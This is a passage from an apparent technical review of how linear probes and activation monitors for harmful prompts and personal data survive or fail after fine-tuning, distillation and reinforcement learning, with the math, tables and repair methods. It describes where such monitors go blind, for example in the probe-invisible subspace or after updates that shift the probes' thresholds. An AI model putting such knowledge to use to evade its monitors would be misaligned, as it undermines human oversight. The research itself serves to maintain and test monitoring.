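Now suppose that the hidden states of each class form a round cloud, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and let $\delta$ be the vector from one centre to the other. The best probe has its weights along $\delta$ and achieves $d' = \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$. A probe whose weights are at an angle $\theta$ to $\delta$ measures a gap of only $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$. The spread of its scores is still $\sigma$, since the clouds are round. So

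$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d'\cos\theta.$$

If the successor's classes are separated by $d' = 2$, its own probe has an AUROC of 0.921. The frozen probe does worse as the angle grows:

| Rotation | Share of $d'$ kept | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 2.00 | 0.921 |
| 17° | 96% | 1.91 | 0.912 |
| 30° | 87% | 1.73 | 0.890 |
| 35° | 82% | 1.64 | 0.877 |
| 60° | 50% | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| 90° | 0% | 0 | 0.500 |

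The losses are small at first because the cosine falls slowly at small angles. A rotation of 35 degrees removes less than a fifth of the separation, which lowers AUROC by 0.044 here. If the classes start further apart, the same rotation lowers AUROC even less, because AUROC is then close to its maximum.

Tsatsos tested the prediction by converting his measured AUROCs back into $d'$ and dividing the frozen probe's $d'$ by that of the successor's own probe. The predicted AUROCs below come from applying the formula to the AUROC of each distilled model's own probe.

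| Distilled from | Predicted share of $d'$ | Measured share of $d'$ | Predicted AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82% | 98% | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 88% | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 92% | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 95% | 0.932 | 0.942 |

### Why the distilled models kept more than predicted

All four frozen probes performed better than predicted, probably because a probe's score depends only on a hidden state's component along the probe's weight vector. Movement perpendicular to that vector does not change the scores, although it can considerably rotate the difference between class means.

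This can raise the share above $\cos\theta$ only if the clouds aren't round. Let hidden states have three coordinates, with a spread of 1 in the first and 10 in the other two. Suppose the base model's class means differ by $(2, 1, 0)$. The second coordinate is so noisy that the best linear probe gives it almost no weight and relies on the first. Fine-tuning then changes the difference of means to $(2, 0, 1)$. The cosine between the two differences is $4/5$, an angle of 37 degrees. A frozen probe keeps more than 99% of the separation, compared with the 80% given by the formula, because the first coordinate hasn't changed and a refitted probe could gain almost nothing from the third.

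Real hidden states are more like this example than like round clouds. Tsatsos scaled every coordinate to the same overall spread before fitting his probes, but the coordinates are correlated, so the spread still differs between directions that combine several of them.

Lee and Kondor use the term *probe-invisible subspace* for the directions to which every linear probe in a set gives zero weight. For a single probe in a 4,096-dimensional space, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. Fine-tuning can rearrange the states freely within those dimensions without changing any of the probe's scores.

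How far the distilled models exceeded the prediction is uncertain. The confidence intervals for the four shares range from ±11 to ±19 percentage points, and Tsatsos gets a significant difference ($p = 0.035$) only by treating the four families as independent observations. The instruction-tuned models kept 88% to 99%, which was above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two. He presents the pattern as exploratory.

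### Stable rankings and unstable thresholds

Tsatsos claims similar accuracy but doesn't claim to have proven equivalence. Any two of his eight training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight results aren't independent and the confidence intervals are too narrow. Even these narrow intervals include a loss of up to 0.045 for one of the distilled models.

The frozen probe's performance also fell much more on some kinds of prompts than on average. With a single fixed layer for Llama-3.1-8B, distillation lowered the probe's average AUROC by 0.019, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events. An auditor who cared about those prompts would have reason to retrain the probe.

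Some of the successful transfer may depend on vocabulary more than harmfulness, because every checkpoint still encodes the words of the prompt. On OR-Bench, a text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.640, and the Llama probe scored only 0.669 on its own base model. The probe's transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether distillation preserved a representation of harm.

AUROC also doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, which would matter in use. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $b$ to every hidden state, every score changes by $w^\top b$, and a filter with a fixed threshold will flag a different number of prompts. On the distilled models, the frozen probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. Even on the base models, the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's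 unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Although the frozen probes worked by AUROC, anyone using one as a filter would have to set its threshold again.

### Fine-tuning that does break frozen probes

Frozen probes don't always keep working after a model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and updated the models in up to 12 ways. Some updates only quantised the weights, storing them with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model. Four kinds of probe, six layers and five probes per setting gave 2,520 comparisons.

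Duan counted a drop in AUROC of 0.05 or more as large. Quantisation caused a large drop in about 1% to 3% of comparisons, LoRA in 43% and QLoRA in 54%. The property being probed mattered just as much. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of comparisons, probes for harmful prompts in 36%, and probes trained on XSTest in only 8%, the lowest rate. Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest, so his results may be more favourable than those for a typical property.

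In most of the failures Duan examined, the information was still there. He refitted probes in 42 comparisons and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. He concludes that fine-tuning had moved the direction without erasing the distinction. He could also repair the frozen probes without new labels by fitting a map between the old and new states. This is much better evidence for reparameterisation than Tsatsos's successful transfers, because refitted probes worked where the old ones had failed.

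Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. Even frozen XSTest probes then lost between 0.048 and 0.098 in AUROC, averaged over six layers. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 examples, yet Tsatsos's frozen probes lost less on XSTest. Their average loss was at most 0.011 with his usual choice of layer and at most 0.019 with a fixed layer.

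Whether a probe survives may depend more on what the training rewards than on the amount of training data, which evidently is not decisive. Bakker and Louizos trained their models to treat unsafe prompts differently from safe ones, the distinction their probes had learned. The distillation data taught reasoning, which required little change to how the models represented that distinction. Duan's results complicate this explanation, because his XSTest probes mostly survived even though some of his updates also trained refusal behaviour.

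The experiments also differ in method. Tsatsos picked the layer where the distinction was clearest, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over fixed layers, whether or not the distinction was clear there. Tsatsos also averaged hidden states over the end of a plain-text prompt, whereas Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format. Token position may matter. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that in two models, from the middle layers onwards, post-training affected the answers through the hidden states after the text the model was judging, not through those of the text itself. Running both kinds of fine-tuning on one base model, with the same layers and token positions, would show how much of the disagreement is due to method.

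### Answers that chat models decline to give

The probes discussed so far classify inputs. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether probes that predict numbers also transfer from base models to chat models. They used Gemma-2 9B, Gemma-2 2B and Yi-6B, and asked about attributes of countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. Chat models often refuse such questions, for instance about the average IQ of people in an occupation. The aim was to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

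Shrivastava and Holtzman ran the base model on a neutral sentence mentioning each country, occupation or name, and saved the last hidden state. They trained a linear regression to predict the base model's answers from these states. Then they applied the regression unchanged to the chat model's hidden states and correlated its predictions with answers they had obtained from the chat model despite its refusals.

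On many attributes, the frozen probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model itself. Transfer worked best for countries and was often clearly worse for political figures and invented names. Where the frozen probe did badly, the chat model's own probe had often done badly too, so there may have been little to transfer. Shrivastava and Holtzman's claim that base-model probes "sometimes" transfer is a fair summary.

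A frozen probe's failure is harder to interpret here than in Tsatsos's experiment. An XSTest prompt has the same label for every model, but a base model and a chat model can give different answers about the same occupation, so the probe could fail because either the coordinates or the answers changed. Success requires both to stay fairly stable, which makes the good results for countries more impressive. However, Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each attribute, so the correlations are probably a little inflated.

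### What successful transfer implies

When a frozen probe works on a successor, the altered weights $G^\top w$ still separate the classes in the old coordinates. For Llama-3.1-8B, $G$ would have about 16.8 million entries, but the test constrains only the 4,096 numbers in $G^\top w$, and only loosely, because many weight vectors separate the same two classes. The remaining dimensions could have rotated, stretched or lost information without affecting the result. A single matrix $G$ may not even fit all the states.

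The result does rule out a thorough scrambling of the coordinates. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.016. If distillation had rotated the whole space at random, a frozen probe with $d' = 2$ on the base model would typically have had an AUROC between about 0.49 and 0.51 on the distilled model. Tsatsos's probes scored between 0.875 and 0.942 on the distilled models, so distillation must have left the direction they use largely in place.

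This supports the claim that the property stayed readable, but not the claim that fine-tuning rewrote it in new coordinates. The simplest explanation of Tsatsos's results is that the coordinates moved too little to matter for this probe. A researcher would have to compare the base and fine-tuned models' hidden states directly to find out whether the rest of the space moved.

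## Measuring and fitting the map between two checkpoints

After running the same inputs through both checkpoints, a researcher can compute a similarity score for the two sets of hidden states or fit a map from one set to the other. Every score is sensitive to some transformations of the hidden states and not others, so two sound measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of checkpoints.

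### Five measures of similarity

The rows of the matrix $X$ are the old hidden states of $n$ inputs, and the rows of $Y$ are the new states of the same inputs. Every measure except the cosine uses matrices with each column's mean subtracted, which removes any constant shift. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions.

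| Measure | Formula | Perfect match | Transformations it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per-example cosine | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i^\top y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$ | 1 | Stretching or shrinking each state along its own direction |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | $\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2$ | 0 | Rotations and shifts |
| Canonical correlation (CCA) | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $(X^\top X)^{-1/2}X^\top Y(Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}$ | 1 | Any invertible affine map |
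| Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) | $\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$ | 1 | Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling |
| Affine regression | $R^2 = 1-\min_B\frac{\lVert XB-Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$ | 1 | Any invertible affine map of $X$; rotations, shifts and uniform scaling of $Y$ |

The mean cosine is 1 minus the drift that Nabi measured.

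Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation that brings the old states closest to the new ones. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y),$$

and only the last term depends on $Q$. If $X^\top Y = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the trace is largest at $Q = UV^\top$, where it equals $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$. One matrix decomposition therefore finds the best rotation.

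CCA finds one direction in each checkpoint such that the inputs' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare networks. CKA compares two tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the dot products between each checkpoint's representations of every pair of inputs. This resembles the similarity analysis that Merchant and colleagues applied to BERT.

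CCA, like a fitted affine map, needs far more inputs than dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, every defined canonical correlation between two matrices of random numbers is 1. CCA also gives a direction containing only faint noise as much weight as the direction of greatest variance. This may explain a result by Kornblith and colleagues, recounted in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), that CCA and its variants failed to match corresponding layers of identical networks trained from different starting weights, whereas CKA succeeded. The choice between CCA and CKA may not matter for coarser questions. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used both CKA and a variant of CCA, and both grouped the networks by architecture.

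Comparing the weights of separately fitted probes is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because the weights can differ even when the model has not changed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times on the same model, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of a probe was 0.82 on LLaMA 3.1 8B (35 degrees apart) and 0.84 on Qwen 2.5 7B (33 degrees). For differences of class means, the median was 0.99.

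### A rotation, a shrinkage and a deletion

Consider the four two-dimensional hidden states $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. The property of interest is the sign of the second coordinate, which accounts for a fifth of the total variance. Suppose fine-tuning either rotates the plane by 90 degrees, divides the second coordinate by 10, or sets it to zero.

| Change | Mean cosine | Procrustes distance | CCA | CKA | $R^2$, new from old | $R^2$, old from new |
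|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide second coordinate by 10 | 0.916 | 3.24 | 1 | 0.971 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete second coordinate | 0.894 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.970 | 1 | 0.8 |

The rotation leaves every state at right angles to its old position, so the mean cosine is 0, about what unrelated vectors would give, while CKA stays at 1, which indicates no change. A researcher would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had rebuilt the representation if they reported only the cosine, or that it had changed nothing if they reported only CKA.

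CKA has the opposite weakness for the other two changes. Its values after the shrinkage and after the deletion differ by less than 0.001, even though a refitted probe predicts the property perfectly after the shrinkage and only at chance after the deletion.

The last two columns show why the direction of a regression matters. After the deletion, the old states still predict the new ones perfectly, because the complete state determines the one with a missing coordinate. The loss appears only in the regression from new to old, so a test of whether fine-tuning erased information should predict the old states from the new ones.

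### Why CKA can stay high when information is lost

The deletion example generalises. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances of the hidden states along their principal axes, and suppose fine-tuning deletes some of those axes and leaves the rest alone. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

CKA squares the variances, so low-variance axes have little effect on it. If a property lies along an axis with 1% of the leading axis's variance, deleting that axis lowers CKA by at most 0.00005. If the representation consists of the leading axis and 100 such axes, those 100 hold half of the total variance, but deleting them all still leaves a CKA of 0.995.

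A few very large coordinates usually dominate a language model's residual stream. A CKA of 0.99 between two checkpoints therefore indicates that the largest directions kept their arrangement, but it provides almost no evidence about a property that accounts for a thousandth of the variance.

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two results on the limits of CKA. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025) showed that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree on average over a range of decoding tasks, so it can be high even when the readouts disagree on a particular task. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found that, in high dimensions, CKA can be manipulated without greatly changing what a network does, so a low value doesn't prove a functional change.

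### Restoring frozen probes with a fitted map

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to estimate $G$ and $b$ and check whether the resulting map restores probes that have stopped working. Dingeto (2026) did this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a study of whether written explanations of hidden states are faithful. Probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps in all three training runs. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different random seeds, in all six pairings. Dingeto then fitted an affine map to about 7,000 pairs of hidden states, without labels. The map restored the probes to their original performance in all nine cases.

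Dingeto then tested how complicated the map has to be. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and the best rotation recovered about half. Recovering nearly all of it took a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64.

The experiment is less like ordinary fine-tuning than the headline suggests. Dingeto doesn't name the models used here, but the number of seeds matches a set of small transformers described elsewhere in the paper. Those have 8 layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, and Dingeto trained them from scratch on 120,000 template stories. The nine cases are presumably the three later checkpoints and the six pairings of separate models. The breakdown by rank comes from only three cases, two of which are pairs of separate models. So the claim that rotation accounts for about half of the drift within one model's training is based on a single pair of checkpoints.

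The result counts against the rotation form of the hypothesis. If the true map had been a rotation, Procrustes analysis would have found it and the probes would have recovered completely. Every invertible matrix is the product of a rotation and a stretch, $G = RS$, and a probe corrected only for $R$ still has the wrong weights wherever $S$ is far from the identity. Recovering half of the loss doesn't mean that half of the change was a rotation, because Procrustes analysis minimises the total squared error and so mainly fits the directions with the most variance, while the probes may have relied on directions with less.

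The range of 16 to 64 may reflect the probes as much as the models. Each story names one of 20 characters, one of 12 places and one of 12 objects before Dingeto reads the hidden state. A linear probe that chooses among 20 names depends on at most 19 dimensions of the hidden state, because only the differences between its weight vectors matter. The three probes together depend on at most $19 + 11 + 11 = 41$ dimensions. A map that corrects those 41 would repair all three probes, even if training had rearranged the other 215 in a different way.

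### The same repair in larger models

Duan found a similar repair in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters but much milder drift than Dingeto did, although Dingeto describes both as the same. The median loss of AUROC was about 0.04 after LoRA and 0.06 after QLoRA, far short of a fall to chance, and about one probe in seven ended below 0.70.

For each combination of model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map from the updated states back to the base model's states, using unlabelled prompts separate from the test data. He then applied the frozen probes to the mapped states. Of 216 cases, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and the maps repaired the other 111.

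| Property | Cases needing repair, all repaired |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 of 54 |
| Harmful prompts | 27 of 54 |
| High-stakes situations | 24 of 54 |
| XSTest (safe and unsafe requests) | 9 of 54 |

Duan's definition of a repair is lenient, requiring only that a probe recover half of its lost AUROC or score above 0.70. The typical repair was much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts. Both made the probes considerably worse, so the repair depends on the true correspondence between old and new states.

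He doesn't report how much of the repair a rotation alone would achieve. His results support the readability form for all four properties and are compatible with both the affine and rotation forms.

### How much a repaired probe proves

A successful repair finds a $G$ that works, but this is weaker evidence for the affine form than it seems. If the fitted map from new to old is $\hat h_{\text{old}} = A h_{\text{new}} + a$, the repaired probe is a linear probe on the new states, with weights $A^\top w$. Least squares fits each output separately, so the repaired score is also the best linear prediction of the old probe's score from the new state.

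Now suppose that fine-tuning has scrambled everything except the property, which remains linearly readable in some new direction. A good probe's score on the old model depends mostly on whether the property is present. Because this can be read from the new state, the new state predicts the old score and the repair works, even though no affine map relates the two sets of states as a whole. The repair succeeds almost automatically once the property is linearly readable in both checkpoints, and a refitted probe already establishes that.

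Dingeto's pairs of separately trained models illustrate the problem. An affine map restored the probes in all six pairings, even though networks that start from different random weights have no shared coordinates to change. The map worked because the networks had learned to represent the same names, places and objects.

Sharing one map among several properties makes the test somewhat harder. Duan used the same map at a given layer for all four properties' probes, and fitted it without information about which directions those probes would use. Lee and Kondor's *probe-visible quotient*, the space that remains after setting aside the probe-invisible subspace, describes what such a test covers. They prove that if two models' probes can express the same family of properties, the models' quotients are the same space up to an invertible linear map. With four probes, the quotient has at most four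 dimensions, while the full space has thousands. A repair therefore confirms that an affine map works on the quotient but doesn't test the rest of the space.

A real test of the affine form would measure how well the map predicts the old states of held-out inputs in every direction, including directions that no probe reads. Dingeto and Duan both judge their maps by how well the maps repair probes. The saved hidden states would be enough to compute the held-out $R^2$ along each principal axis. If $R^2$ stayed close to 1 even on the low-variance axes, one could reasonably say that fine-tuning had changed the coordinates without erasing information.

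### Training after which refitted probes fail

Some kinds of training do remove linearly readable information. Dingeto added an objective that pulls each hidden state towards a reconstruction of itself. The model did not get worse at predicting text, but even freshly trained probes lost accuracy at every strength tested, and no affine map could restore it.

The objective penalises whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Let a hidden state be $(u, v)$ and its reconstruction $(u, 0)$. The squared distance between them is $v^2$, and each step of gradient descent multiplies $v$ by a number below 1. At 0.98 per step, $v$ shrinks about 24,000-fold in 500 steps. In exact arithmetic this is still invertible, but a probe would need enormous weights to undo it, and rounding or noise would soon swamp what was left, so the shrinkage gradually erases the information. The language-modelling loss can't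 prevent this if later predictions don't depend on $v$, as with the place and the object in the template stories once the model has passed them.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with extra output layers that made 64 chosen words easy to read from its hidden states. Dingeto then removed those layers and trained the model for another 2,000 steps on web text with the usual next-token loss, fitting new probes during this training.

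| Steps without the extra layers | AUROC, one group of chosen words | AUROC, words never chosen | Accuracy at naming the word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.808 | 99.1% |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 32.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.802 | 16.9% |
| Comparison model after 2,000 steps | 0.770 | – | 13.6% |

Almost all of the added readability was gone by the end, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps. Training on new text from the original corpus gave the same result, so the change of corpus wasn't the cause.

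These probes used a penalty on their weights, which can make a shrunken component look erased. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a weaker penalty evidently didn't recover anything more. Dingeto had earlier picked the best penalty between 10 and 10,000, and a rerun with the penalty fixed at 10,000 gave the same AUROCs to three decimals.

The readability form of the hypothesis is therefore false for these words. They were unusual because an extra objective had put them there and the next training stage dropped it. Applying that objective at every tenth step was enough to keep most of the benefit. Words that Dingeto had never singled out stayed as readable as before. Fine-tuning most likely preserves what still helps reduce its own loss and lets other things decay, quickly or slowly. If so, a property that pretraining made readable because it helped reduce the loss should usually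 survive a short post-training run on similar text, but the same can't be assumed of a property that developers trained in to make monitoring easier.

### Reasoning models turned into embedding models

An embedding model converts a text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Developers often build one from a language model by contrastive learning, which trains the model to give matching texts vectors with a higher cosine similarity than those of texts that don't match. Chan and colleagues tested whether a model trained to reason makes a better starting point than its base, and found hardly any difference. Across four pairs of models and three benchmarks, starting from the version trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, rather than from the base, changed the score by between −0.26 and +0.67 points.

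To find out why, they compared hidden states at every layer. Their main example of reinforcement learning is NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the product of an unusually long run, which they compared with the model it started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For contrast they compared that DeepSeek model with its own base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from which DeepSeek made it by supervised fine-tuning. They drew four conclusions about reinforcement learning:

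- It preserved the global geometry. Linear CKA stayed high, whereas it dropped after supervised fine-tuning.
- It preserved the linear readout. Frozen probes for news topics transferred better than they did after supervised fine-tuning.
- It changed the local geometry irreversibly. Many hidden states had different nearest neighbours afterwards, and contrastive learning did not bring the old ones back.
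- It shifted the coordinate basis, noticeably only in the long run, and contrastive learning reversed the shift.

They measured local geometry by finding each state's $k$ nearest neighbours in both checkpoints, then dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either set. With $k=5$, the average was 0.455 after the long reinforcement learning run and 0.052 after supervised fine-tuning. This means that states kept roughly three of their five neighbours after reinforcement learning, but only about one for every two states after supervised fine-tuning. Contrastive learning barely changed the reinforcement learning average, leaving it at 0.451.

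A rotation leaves every state's neighbours as they were, so these overlaps rule out a pure rotation in both cases. They say nothing against a general affine map. A stretch changes which states are close together and loses no information, and because the cosines were not centred, even a constant shift could change the neighbours. High CKA alongside altered neighbourhoods is what one would expect if the few largest directions held still while many small ones moved. (*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models, which would be less dominated by the overall layout.)

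Calling the change "irreversible" overstates the result, which is only that one 782-step run of contrastive learning did not undo it. Chan and colleagues don't report the overlap between two embedding models trained from the same starting point with different seeds. If that overlap were also around 0.45, the remaining difference would come from the contrastive learning itself.

### When the fitted rotation depends on the text

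The evidence about the coordinate basis warrants more caution. Chan and colleagues computed the best rotation between each pair of checkpoints and measured how much it mixes coordinates. They treated the squared entries in each row of its matrix as probabilities, averaged the rows' entropies, and rescaled the result so that 1 means each old coordinate maps to exactly one new coordinate and 0 means every new coordinate draws equally on all the old ones. For hidden states of this size, a random rotation would score about 0.10.

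| Pair | Training | Hard maths solutions | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron | Long reinforcement learning | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B and Polaris-4B | Reinforcement learning | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and a PPO-trained version | Reinforcement learning | 0.634 | 0.992 |
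| Qwen2.5-0.5B and SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.992 | 0.998 |

They describe the map for the long run as nearly a permutation of the coordinates. The map between these two checkpoints scored 0.834 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, but 0.161 on maths solutions, which is much closer to the score of a random rotation.

A change of coordinates can't depend on which text the model is reading, so if one $G$ relates the checkpoints, fitting it on any sufficiently varied set of inputs should recover it. Either no single rotation relates these two models, or the maths data were too narrow to determine it. The second explanation is quite plausible because the maths states came from only 32 correct solutions. In directions where hidden states barely vary, tiny differences can change the fitted rotation, and the entropy measure counts these poorly determined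 directions as heavily as all the others.

The same problem could explain the "reversible" drift. After contrastive learning, the score for the long maths run rose from 0.161 to 0.863, which Chan and colleagues interpret as the two models' coordinates coming back together. But the contrastive loss depends only on cosines between embeddings, which don't change when all the embeddings are rotated together, so it isn't obvious why the coordinates would realign. Contrastive learning also tends to spread embeddings more evenly over the available dimensions, which would make the rotation easier to estimate. Perhaps the coordinates had hardly moved before contrastive learning, as the MMLU-Pro score suggests. Fitting the rotation on half of a large, varied set of texts and testing it on the other half would show whether they had.

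For ordinary reinforcement learning runs, the best rotation on MMLU-Pro is close to the identity, with scores above 0.96. The readability form of the hypothesis probably holds, but there is little change of coordinates for it to explain. This agrees with Tsatsos's preliminary run and makes Nabi's 63 degrees harder to attribute to GRPO, since the pair closest in size to his model has scores above 0.99. One benchmark result also supports the idea that a mismatched base could explain his drift. An embedding model built from Qwen3-0.6B scored 12 points lower on a multilingual benchmark than one built from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, so Alibaba's post-training evidently changed that small model a good deal.

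Supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning model's output, by contrast, lowered CKA and changed almost all of the neighbours, which rules out a rotation. The map could still be affine, because Chan and colleagues did not fit a general affine map. Their frozen probes also transferred less well than Tsatsos's did after the same kind of distillation, but he used larger models and probed for a different property, so the two results don't contradict each other.

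### Probes defined by inputs instead of coordinates

Leask and Al Moubayed instead build probes that an affine map doesn't affect. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of hidden states, sometimes as few as 10, and report that the probe performs as well as before. An earlier method by Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed describes hidden states using a dictionary built from other hidden states.

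The advantage of such a recipe is that inputs mean the same thing to every checkpoint, while coordinates may not. Suppose a direction is $\delta = \sum_i \alpha_i h_{\text{old}}(x_i)$. Run the same inputs through the new checkpoint and use the same weights:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i h_{\text{new}}(x_i) = G\delta + b\sum_i\alpha_i.$$

If the weights sum to zero, the shift cancels and leaves $G\delta$, which is what an affine map would turn the direction $\delta$ into, and we don't have to estimate $G$ to get it.

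That is enough for a difference of class means. Probe weights transform by $G^{-\top}$ instead, but correcting for the covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states takes care of this. The new covariance is $G\Sigma G^\top$, and

$$(G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}G\delta = G^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The right-hand side is the old probe $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, corrected exactly for the change of coordinates. A developer could compute the left-hand side from the chosen inputs and a large sample of unlabelled text.

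Leask and Al Moubayed report that, in some cases, probes transferred badly from base to fine-tuned models partly because of simple transformations of subspaces, and that the structure of the space had changed less than other methods indicated. This supports the affine form as a partial explanation in those cases. The remaining failures need another explanation.

### Recalibrating a probe after an update

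Fine-tuning often damages frozen probes and a fitted map often repairs them, so a developer who keeps the old checkpoint can usually recalibrate without new labels. She runs several thousand unlabelled prompts through both models and fits the map from new to old. For a single probe, she can instead regress the old probe's scores on the new hidden states. This gives the same answer as fitting the whole map, and in 4,096 dimensions it takes 4,097 coefficients rather than 16.8 million. For a set of probes, Lee and Kondor similarly aligned only the directions the probes read, and transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels for the second model. Their method also shows when those directions miss information required for monitoring.

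The unlabelled prompts have to include examples of the property. If none of them contains personal data, the regression cannot learn where the new model represents it.

The procedure also assumes that the property takes the same value in both models. This holds for whether a prompt contains a phone number, but training can change whether the model believes a statement or intends to deceive, and a map fitted to reproduce the old model's states may hide that change. For properties like these, the developer needs fresh labels that describe the new model.

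Least-squares predictions vary less than the quantities they predict, so a high threshold set before the update will flag too few prompts when applied to the repaired scores. For example, if the new states account for 64% of the variance in the old scores, the repaired scores have 80% of the old standard deviation. Duan reports that none of his repaired probes needed its scores recalibrated, but he judged repairs by AUROC, which doesn't change when scores are rescaled.

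Checking every probe after each update takes a lot of work when there are many probes and frequent updates. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before the update, such as the layer, the property and the probe's performance on the base model. On types of update left out of its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual deterioration, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. The advantage was much smaller on a language model it hadn't been trained on (0.67 against 0.64), so a developer who adopts a new base model should check every probe.

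A few hundred labelled examples are still worth keeping for the final check. If the repaired probe fails on them, the developer should train a new probe on the new checkpoint with labels. If that also fails, as it did after training with Dingeto's reconstruction objective, recalibration can't help. The developer then has to look for the property in another layer or with a nonlinear probe, or retrain the model to represent it.

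## Telling erased, rerouted and rescaled information apart

A fitted map describes how hidden states moved, but not whether the model still uses the information they encode. After fine-tuning, a distinction might still be readable from the hidden states but no longer affect the model's output, or the model might still use it even though it accounts for only a hundredth of its former share of the variance. These cases are hard to tell apart in ordinary language models because nobody can list all the information a model could lose without affecting its reward. Li and colleagues therefore post-trained small networks on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate exactly which information doesn't affect the reward.

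### An artificial world with a task and a nuisance

The sequences come from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state the observer never sees. At each step the model emits a token with probabilities that depend on the state, and the state may then change. In the main experiment the state consists of a task variable $c$ and a nuisance variable $f$, each with three possible values. They change independently, $c$ with probability 0.1 per step and $f$ with probability 0.15. Each of the six possible tokens combines one of three symbols for $c$ with one of two symbols for $f$. The symbol for $c$ is correct 85% of the time. The first two values of $f$ each produce their own symbol 95% of the time, and the third produces either one equally often.

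To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer needs a *belief state*, the probability of each of the nine hidden states given the tokens so far. When token $o$ arrives, Bayes's rule turns the belief $b$ into

$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,E_{i,o}\,T_{ij}}{\sum_i b_i\,E_{i,o}},$$

where $E_{i,o}$ is the probability that state $i$ emits $o$, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ changes into state $j$.

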